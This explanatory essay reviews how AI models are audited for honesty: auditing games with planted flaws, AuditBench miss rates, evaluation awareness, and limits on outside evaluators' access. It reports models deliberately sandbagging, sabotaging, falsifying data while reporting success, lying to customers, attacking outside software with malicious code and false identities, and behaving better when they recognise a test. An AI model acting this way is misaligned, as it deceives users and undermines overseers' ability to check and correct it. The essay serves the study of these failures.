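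Staff are better placed to notice omissions. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to a report that month by the outlet Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson had worked on turning test results into published text and gave up a senior position to leave, so his criticism deserves more weight than the same words from a competitor. But readers of a system card can't tell from a complaint about culture which statements to doubt, and OpenAI's reply is too general for them to check.

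## Experiments that hide a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it

The bookkeeper example used an invented miss rate, and a passed audit is hard to interpret without a real one. Researchers can't measure that rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows beforehand which of them are dishonest. So they train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to look for it.

Researchers call such an experiment an auditing game. A red team plants the flaw and keeps a record of it. A blue team gets the model without the record, investigates for a limited time and gives a verdict, which is then checked against the record. The blue team has to start without knowing the flaw, because an investigator who already knows that a model secretly favours one country will see the bias in answers that would look ordinary to anyone else, and will credit the discovery to whatever tool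 they were using.

### The game Anthropic ran in 2025

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games as a way to check alignment audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a sycophantic form of reward hacking and to keep this aim secret. Reward hacking means seeking high scores from whatever grades the model instead of doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Four teams of researchers who did not know the aim looked for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger experiment that Marks also worked on.

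The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sorts the techniques for this kind of investigation into three groups. Some search the training data for the origin of suspicious behaviour. Black-box techniques use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box techniques use its weights or internal activity. Marks and colleagues introduced a black-box technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

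Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four examined the same model with the same flaw. The game included no models that looked suspicious but had no hidden flaw, so it could not show how often auditors report a flaw that isn't there. The same people also can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic addressed that last problem by replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up from July 2025, a single agent solved the same puzzle 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, but when researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. That figure may be inflated, because Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agents. The tools that mattered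 most, which customers don't have, were a search engine for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which make a model's internal activity readable.

Most human teams succeeded on the same model where an agent working alone succeeded about one time in eight. The miss rate therefore depends on the auditor and the tools as well as the model. An assurance that names only the model leaves out most of what a reader needs to estimate that rate.

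### Fifty-six models with fourteen flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 flaws in four versions, using different training recipes. Several of the flaws are clear failures of honesty. One version invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. Another responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the expected tests and presenting it as a complete solution. Others agree with users who are wrong, favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or give nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic.

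The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| What the agent could use | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
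| Conversation, plus summaries of an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that starts the target's replies for it in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus replies from the target after researchers steer its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

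The agent did best with black-box tools that customers don't have. The three best tools all need control over the format of the exchange and a second model to produce a large variety of prompts. With ordinary conversation, which is roughly what a user of a chat program can do, the agent missed almost two-thirds of the flaws.

White-box tools helped less than their reputation suggests. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the versions that were easiest to audit, and lowered it slightly on the hardest. This was partly because the agent often failed to use what the tools showed it. One version passes off code written to beat the tests as finished work, which of the 14 flaws is the closest to the bookkeeper's unopened invoices. When the agent examined this version, one tool pointed to internal features concerned with the input and output formats of programming contests.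 Despite this strong hint, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw.

The model that flatters Anthropic's staff is hard to audit for a different reason. It behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic, so an auditor who never mentions it sees nothing wrong. None of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated these users with how it treated everyone else. The agent identified the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

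Steering towards honesty (the table's last row) did more harm than good because the agent wasted time on false confessions. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so a model's confession is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) describes a way to get better confessions from models with hidden flaws. For each of 14 AuditBench models, the researchers trained an unmodified copy of Llama to imitate the model's answers to everyday questions. This training transferred knowledge of the flaw more readily than the habit of hiding it. An auditor who saw three of a copy's answers to a direct question about hidden goals could name at least the topic of the flaw 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the original. To check whether the procedure produces false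 confessions, the researchers repeated it with a model that had no planted flaw. False confessions stayed at or below 1.5 per cent for 12 of the 14 flaws but reached 16.5 per cent for the other two, because a model pressed to name its secret goal sometimes makes up a plausible one. The gains were much smaller when the copy started from a smaller Llama model, and when the original had been trained more thoroughly to hide its flaw.

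### Games in which some of the models are innocent

An auditing game in which every model has a hidden flaw rewards auditors for being suspicious, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without one. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. Their red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose. The other three did not, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

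A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. For another 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. They mainly did this by teaching a model one correct answer to a test question, then checking whether its score jumped.

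| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tests only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The probes had detected deception in Cedar, but they had also flagged innocent models, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them. With training access, the team caught Cedar and cleared Maple but made a new mistake about Oak, so it judged two of the five correctly.

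The team misjudged Oak because they didn't have time to train it on the hacking tests. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have persuaded the team. They don't count this as a success for the method, because by then everyone knew the answer.

False alarms matter to users too. In the bookkeeper's example, an honest model passed the test 95 per cent of the time, so a failure was almost conclusive. In this game, none of the three models without a hidden flaw passed at first, and only one did at the end. When auditors are that suspicious, an unfavourable verdict is weak evidence against the model, even if they report it candidly.

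*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of Anthropic's own audits, which did much better. Researchers trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two innocent variants. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human auditor then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly.

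The agent on its own would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always noted it when reviewing individual transcripts, but these cases did not show up in its overall report or the average scores. The human found them by reading the transcripts that had scored worst. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 relies heavily on average scores from an automated audit of this kind, and readers can see the averages but not most of the transcripts.

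The game shows that Anthropic can catch a model that sabotages fairly openly, but it is limited evidence about audits in general. The human auditor, Sam Bowman, does the same job in Anthropic's real audits before release, so few outsiders would have been as well prepared. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing from an auditor.

### What each level of access lets an auditor say

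These games gave the auditors far more access than outside evaluators usually get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the auditor has. It uses these to define three access levels, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The levels are meant for evaluating dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and the last column of the table extends them to honesty.

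| Access level | What the auditor gets | What a clean result would support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety filters, basic facts about training, and at least 20 working days | The auditor saw no lies in its own tests, and the written reasoning did not contradict the answers |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus the ability to train the model on the auditor's data, the probabilities behind its words, and details of the developer's test methods | Further training brought out no hidden dishonesty, and the developer's honesty tests were sound in design |
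| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activity, a detailed breakdown of its training data, the developer's full test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 working days | The auditor found no internal sign that the model took its statements to be false, and the developer's transcripts bear out its published results |

An honesty auditor eventually has to ask what the model took to be true. At AL1 the auditor can only infer this from the model's words, including its written reasoning, which OpenAI admits has become less informative in Astra. At AL3 the auditor can check this more directly, but the probes in the UK game show how unreliable such checks can be when an innocent model has unusual habits.

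The levels also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AL1, the developer might state only whether its own tests agreed with the auditor's, as OpenAI once did for METR, an outside evaluation group. At AL3, the auditor can check that statement against the developer's full transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but the games only partly support this. Training access, which belongs to AL2, exposed Cedar, and a search of the training data helped to solve Anthropic's 2025 puzzle. In AuditBench, though, an agent with well-designed black-box tools did better than the same agent with a view of the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It measures how an audit's performance varies with access, data and computing power together, and concludes that for some tasks an auditor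 who sees only outputs can do as well as one with deeper access, given enough data and computing power. It recommends that rules for audits specify all three instead of access alone.

Auditors also need enough time, as Oak shows, because deep access is of little use without it. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, although the EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

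### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers plant the flaws in these experiments deliberately. If real dishonesty arises by accident during training, it may be easier or harder to find than the planted kind, and the miss rates from these experiments would then be wrong for real models.

There are good reasons to think planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. Their models that learned the flaw from documents describing it were much easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. Treutlein and colleagues concede that their saboteurs misbehaved in some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor extra chances to catch them. The most worrying case may be a capable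 model that wants to deceive, recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model does this reliably, so the experiments leave this case out.

But in some respects the games were harder for auditors than real audits would be. The UK red team tried to beat the auditors, as a malicious developer might, and trained the models directly to sandbag, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A real model might have to work out when and how to underperform in reasoning that an auditor could read. Taylor and colleagues think that without such special training, today's models probably could not consistently sandbag without being detected, though they don't guarantee it. In the Anthropic game, even the innocent variants behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells. If they had behaved as well as those models, auditors could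 have identified the sabotaging variants from average scores alone.

Taylor and colleagues present their game as a way to discover how audits fail, and say they are not estimating how often they do. Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the objection by varying how they plant the flaws. They recommend testing auditors on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which training method will best resemble a future model. Their own results varied widely with the method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3 per cent of flaws in the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent in the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 flaws.

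Auditors can avoid the objection by looking for natural flaws, but then they have no known flaw to check their findings against. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed released models in simulated jobs and searched for serious misconduct. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it had been ordered to run. It secretly replaced the key data with zeros, reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when asked directly. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, including 11 in which it did so covertly. Ten other models did not interfere covertly in any of their 200 combined runs.

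Nobody planted that behaviour, so its discovery is better evidence that auditors can find real dishonesty than the result of any auditing game. It doesn't show how much they missed. Lynch and colleagues warn that they tuned the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the situation that would trigger the behaviour.

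### The miss rates, and the models they describe

| Experiment | Auditor | Flaws missed | Flawed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Human teams | 1 of 4 attempts | One model with one hidden aim |
| The same game | One AI agent | 87% of attempts | The same model |
| AuditBench | AI agent, conversation only | 64.5% of attempts | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B |
| AuditBench | AI agent with the best tool | 42.0% of attempts | The same 56 |
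| UK sandbagging game | Human team, with or without training access | 1 of 2 models | Two versions of Llama 3.3 70B |
| Anthropic's saboteur game | Human with an AI agent | 0 of 3 models | Three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| The same game | AI agent alone | 2 of 3 models | The same three |

The games with human auditors are too small to give a useful estimate of how often auditors miss a flaw. Auditors missed none of three saboteurs, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 71 per cent for the miss rate. They missed one of two sandbaggers, which gives an interval of 1 to 99 per cent.

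AuditBench is large enough to give stable percentages, but they come from a small AI agent examining an open model from 2024. They also measure how often the agent failed to name the flaw, and an auditor who cannot name a flaw might still be uneasy enough to withhold approval. But the agent, unlike a real auditor, knew there was a flaw to find.

If the bookkeeper borrows these figures anyway, and still assumes that an honest model passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass from the agent that could only converse with the model raises belief in the model's honesty from 0.50 to 0.60. A pass from the agent with its best tool raises it to 0.69. For the hardest group of models, using the average miss rate over all tools, a pass raises it to 0.55. The invented miss rate of 0.30 gave 0.76.

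None of these experiments planted a flaw in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so they don't show how often auditors would miss one in either model. The closest evidence comes from the game with variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, and it covers only sabotage that the model was not trained to hide.

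## Outside testers whom the model can recognise

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deception, tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before Anthropic released the model in September 2025. The model never engaged in strategic deception in these tests, while comparison models did so up to 12 per cent of the time, depending on the task. But its reasoning referred unambiguously to a test 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it had recognised the test. In a summary in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Apollo wrote that it could not rule out that the model deceived less partly because it was aware of being evaluated.

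Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a careful and candid auditor can still describe behaviour that ordinary users never see. The bookkeeper would then be using the same model the auditor examined and reading an unbiased report about it, but the miss rate would be higher than the auditor thought.

Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its reasoning or answers, which is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. The UK AI Security Institute, which also examined Sonnet 4.5, found that the model commented on being in an evaluation in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as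 earlier models.

### Whether noticing a test changes what a model does

Something other than the belief that it is being tested might make a model more honest in the runs where it mentions a test. An outlandish scenario, for example, could make it both suspicious and more cautious. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn described an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI to separate these explanations. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers deleted mentions of a test from a model's reasoning, and fell when they inserted such mentions into reasoning that had none.

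When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thinks questions about causation remain, but both experiments had similar results.

They don't show that the model was trying to fool anyone. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic suspected a more innocent explanation, that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. The company still called the effect problematic. The motive makes little difference to users, because a model that is careful only when reminded will misreport invoices in ordinary use.

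Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was generally safe. It argued that the model's behaviour in tests broadly matched its behaviour in training and in trial use inside and outside the company. It also argued that the model was mostly suspicious of scenarios that a human reader would have found odd too, and that many subtler scenarios raised no suspicion. The first argument is better because it doesn't depend on the model saying what it has noticed. The second does, and Anthropic soon had less confidence that a model would say when it recognised a test. In October 2025 it declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the tests were all variants of three stories, and that because Haiku had often identified them as tests, it had probably recognised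 the rest without mentioning it.

### The verdict that Apollo withheld

Three months later Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model in early February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo declined because it judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. Anthropic printed Apollo's explanation in the system card, including a warning that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

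Evaluation awareness was therefore Apollo's main reason, but the schedule also mattered. With more time, Apollo might have built scenarios that the model found believable. Hobbhahn says that making scenarios believable has become a separate and awkward stage of test design, because models hold false beliefs that a realistic scenario can contradict. One OpenAI model did not accept that a successor called o4 could exist, so Apollo had to rewrite the whole scenario to fit that belief.

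Apollo could truthfully have said that it tested Opus 4.6 and found nothing egregious, but many readers would have taken that as an endorsement. By refusing to put its name to a clean result, Apollo avoided giving an assurance that its tests could not support, which is a reason to take its other reports more seriously.

The UK institute tested the same model for three working days and reported that it saw no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. It also repeated its comparison of what models say about tests with what they can recognise.

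| What the UK institute measured | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in which the model mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correct choices when asked which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Single test conversations recognised as tests when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the middle row. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising a test and by far the least likely to mention one. Someone who looked only at the top row would have concluded that the problem was going away. Apollo had found that the same model often mentioned tests in other scenarios, so even a simple count of mentions depends heavily on who is testing and how.

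A third outside tester, Andon Labs, found plain dishonesty in Opus 4.6 without looking for it. Andon has models run a simulated vending-machine business to see how much money they can make. According to Andon, Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. After promising one customer $3.50, it reasoned that it could skip the payment because "every dollar counts". Its instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits, so the result is weak evidence of how a bookkeeper's assistant with ordinary instructions would behave. But it suggests that a test of something other than honesty can bring out lies that an obvious honesty test would not.

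Training seems to produce evaluation awareness without anyone intending it. Hobbhahn reports that mentions of evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late version of one experimental OpenAI model. In a smaller training run, the researchers removed every example that mentioned a test, and awareness still rose. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentions tests much more than its predecessors and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The company reports only modest effects on behaviour so far.

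### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, including two days of high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It looked for strategic deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. In one, where the model helped with AI welfare research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or kept quiet about what it had done.

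At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included references to a possible test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said in OpenAI's system card that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way.

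Some arithmetic shows why Apollo was so cautious. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test. If it recognised 41.1 per cent of the 10,000 runs, all 17 falsifications came from the other 5,890, and its falsification rate in those runs was 0.29 per cent, which is still tiny. The rate would be 1.7 per cent if it recognised 90 per cent of the runs, and 17 per cent if it recognised 99 per cent. To match Sol's rate, Astra would have to have recognised about 99.5 per cent.

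The runs shared a scenario, so they may not have been separate chances for the model to notice a test. A clue that gives away one run may give away nearly all of them, which is what Anthropic feared with Haiku 4.5. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone should trust the other 80 per cent of runs when a model mentions a test in 20 per cent. For Astra, the answer could move the estimate from well below 1 per cent to an alarming level, and Apollo had no good way to find it in three days. Astra probably falsifies labels less often than Sol in this scenario, but it is much less clear how often it would deceive someone when it didn't suspect a test.

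The UK institute designed a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra a simulated hacking challenge that previous attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses, so Astra could not reach anything real. In some runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code and offered it to an open-source project as a normal contribution, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions beforehand to win their trust.

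Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed. The institute then edited the instructions to rule out access more explicitly, which reduced the number to 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. In a set of runs with the vaguer instructions, chosen as more likely to produce attacks, Astra's reasoning always discussed what was in scope. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including some that it had recognised as automated.

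Both figures are true, but an auditor who quoted only one would give readers a very different idea of Astra. The 12 per cent figure is probably more relevant for most users, because people seldom write down every prohibition they consider obvious. For example, a bookkeeper would not think to tell a model not to invent a supplier.

Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they don't exist, the test makes it look worse than it is. In Apollo's test, recognising the test would have made the model look better. Readers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by discounting every result by the same amount in the same direction.

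The institute doesn't yet know how much the suspicion affected Astra and is running further experiments. It notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model's statement that its environment is simulated is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well if it believed the environment was real. In another of the institute's tests, agents had live internet access but permission to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI counts 19 incidents from that test, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

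### Users whose names the model knows

A model can also respond differently depending on who is asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads, so an auditor who logs in with a work account is identifiable to the model. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues worked with Transluce, an independent non-profit AI lab, to study what models do with this information, and published the study in August 2026.

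They made up profiles for 280 users in four groups of 70. One group was well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers, and another was invented people with the same employers. The other two were celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes, and ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. Every user gave Claude the same four tasks, each with about 100 items, and none of the tasks related to who the user was.

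| Task | Average change for well-known AI people, compared with ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then state how likely it is to act that way | Confidence 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimate the chance of solving a very hard exam question | Estimate 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade an AI assistant's reply out of 10 | Grade 0.11 points lower |
| Answer a request that sounds harmful but may be innocent | Similar rate of refusal, but 10 percentage points more likely to reason first |

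These averages are small, but the changes for some people were much larger. When Zhong and colleagues ranked the 280 users by the size of the effect, AI safety researchers took all of the top five places and eight of the top ten, although only 23 of the users were safety researchers. The largest effect was for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5.0 percentage points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results describe how a model reacts to a name and imply nothing about the person.

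Fame alone did not have this effect, since the celebrities hardly changed Claude's confidence. Invented people at the same organisations moved the results in the same direction, but less, so the employer had some effect on its own.

To test whether other models do the same, Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with two ordinary users and two invented Anthropic employees on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell than with the ordinary users in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Confidence did not rise significantly in any model. Grades fell in a similar pattern.

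Older models often mentioned who the user was in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64 per cent of its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. In the newest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3 per cent, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63 per cent, was an exception. Developers of closed models often provide only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave such remarks out. But when Zhong and colleagues switched off Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning, at least 80 per cent of the average drop in confidence remained. Most of the effect evidently doesn't depend on written reasoning, so monitoring the reasoning would not catch it.

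Telling the model that the user is an auditor had a larger effect than the average famous name. Zhong and colleagues wrote profiles for 32 invented employees of leading AI companies, describing each as someone who tests AI models for misaligned behaviour, and Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points on average. For some of these users, Claude mentioned the idea of an evaluation in 48 per cent of its responses. An auditor can avoid this by using an anonymous account, but avoiding every name or employer that might matter is harder because they differ between models. In a full repetition with GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th, and an invented employee of Redwood Research, a real AI safety organisation, ranked second.

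Zhong and colleagues measured self-reported confidence, grading and suspicion. They did not catch models lying to anyone, and they found no obvious harm in the changes. They didn't check whether the lower confidence was more or less accurate. A model that claims less certainty to a safety researcher may be giving the researcher a better answer than everyone else gets, which would itself be a fault. It may also just be giving a more hedged answer.

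The choice of tasks also favoured finding an effect. Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot and expanded only the tasks in which the user's identity seemed to matter. In one of the tasks they dropped, the model had to judge whether transcripts contained reward hacking, which is close to an auditor's own work. They suspect that identity matters less when a question has a clear answer. Whether a model opened all forty invoices has a clear answer, so the bookkeeper has less reason to worry about this effect than someone who asks a model for its opinion.

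Even when run from anonymous accounts, many alignment tests would miss a model that treated a particular minister or chief executive differently, because the tests use invented names and companies.

### Testing compared with sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors should not rely on test environments alone. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that they need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user identities, was not convinced that reading random conversations would be enough. He said it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

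Chiodo's proposal works best for common faults. If a model regularly claims to have finished work that it hasn't, a few hundred real conversations will contain examples, and because the users and their names are real, there is no staged scenario for the model to recognise. Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare faults. A tester needs about 1,760 runs of the right scenario to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 0.17 per cent of runs, as Astra's false labels did. If that scenario came up in one real conversation in a thousand (an invented figure), an auditor would have to read about 1.8 million conversations for the same chance. By then people would have been using the model for some time and would already have relied on the false labels.

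Real conversations are also harder to grade than test tasks. A tester who builds a task knows the right answer and keeps a log of what the model did. An auditor reading a stranger's conversation may have neither, and without them can't tell a convincing lie from the truth. The developer also holds the conversations, which are private. Unless the auditor can draw the sample independently, users must again trust the developer, this time to provide a fair selection.

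Some methods fall between the two. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran an automated monitor over about 10 per cent of the model's actions while staff used it for everyday programming. The monitor found occasional careless steps with security but no attempts to hide them. This partly answers Steinhardt, because the monitor covered real use before the release. But the users were Anthropic employees, and Zhong and colleagues found that an Anthropic email address can change a model's behaviour.

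OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks using real conversations with simulated endings. To test how realistic the endings were, OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real version from a pair. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen 50 per cent of the time. Outside auditors could also use this method if a developer gave them the conversations to start from.

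Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes a different remedy. It argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because evaluation awareness increasingly affects deception tests that rely on its outputs. Such access might show that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, though the auditing games give little reason to expect internal tools to do this reliably. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends standard access for outside evaluators, readable reasoning and stronger safeguards after release, so that less depends on the tests.

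Hobbhahn worries that any attempt to fix the problem could merely hide it. If testers keep rewriting a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests, they may have made it more realistic or just found a version that the model recognises as a test without saying so. Sampling real use avoids this uncertainty because there is no scenario to rewrite.

A business that keeps logs can check a sample of reports itself. If the bookkeeper's assistant misreported one job in twenty, a colleague who compared its reports on 59 randomly chosen jobs with the logs would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report.

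## METR's audits at OpenAI and Anthropic and the companies' power to redact them

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable AI models, assessed OpenAI and Anthropic several times in 2026. Much of what the companies showed it was confidential, so METR had to agree with them on what it could tell the public, and the terms varied between audits.

None of the audits set out to measure honesty. METR mainly studies what AI systems can do and whether people could lose control of them, so its findings bear on honesty only indirectly. If METR concludes that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the bookkeeper still doesn't know whether the model opened the invoices. But an honesty auditor with deep access would also see confidential material of this kind and have to negotiate over publishing it.

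METR also restricts what its own staff can know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make developers more willing to share information, but they presumably limit how many colleagues can check an auditor's work.

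### Four companies and the right to leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after these decisions.

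METR asked whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down, and it expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. But until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal. The companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

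METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they make the report more likely to omit a fault. METR stands by its conclusions and says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

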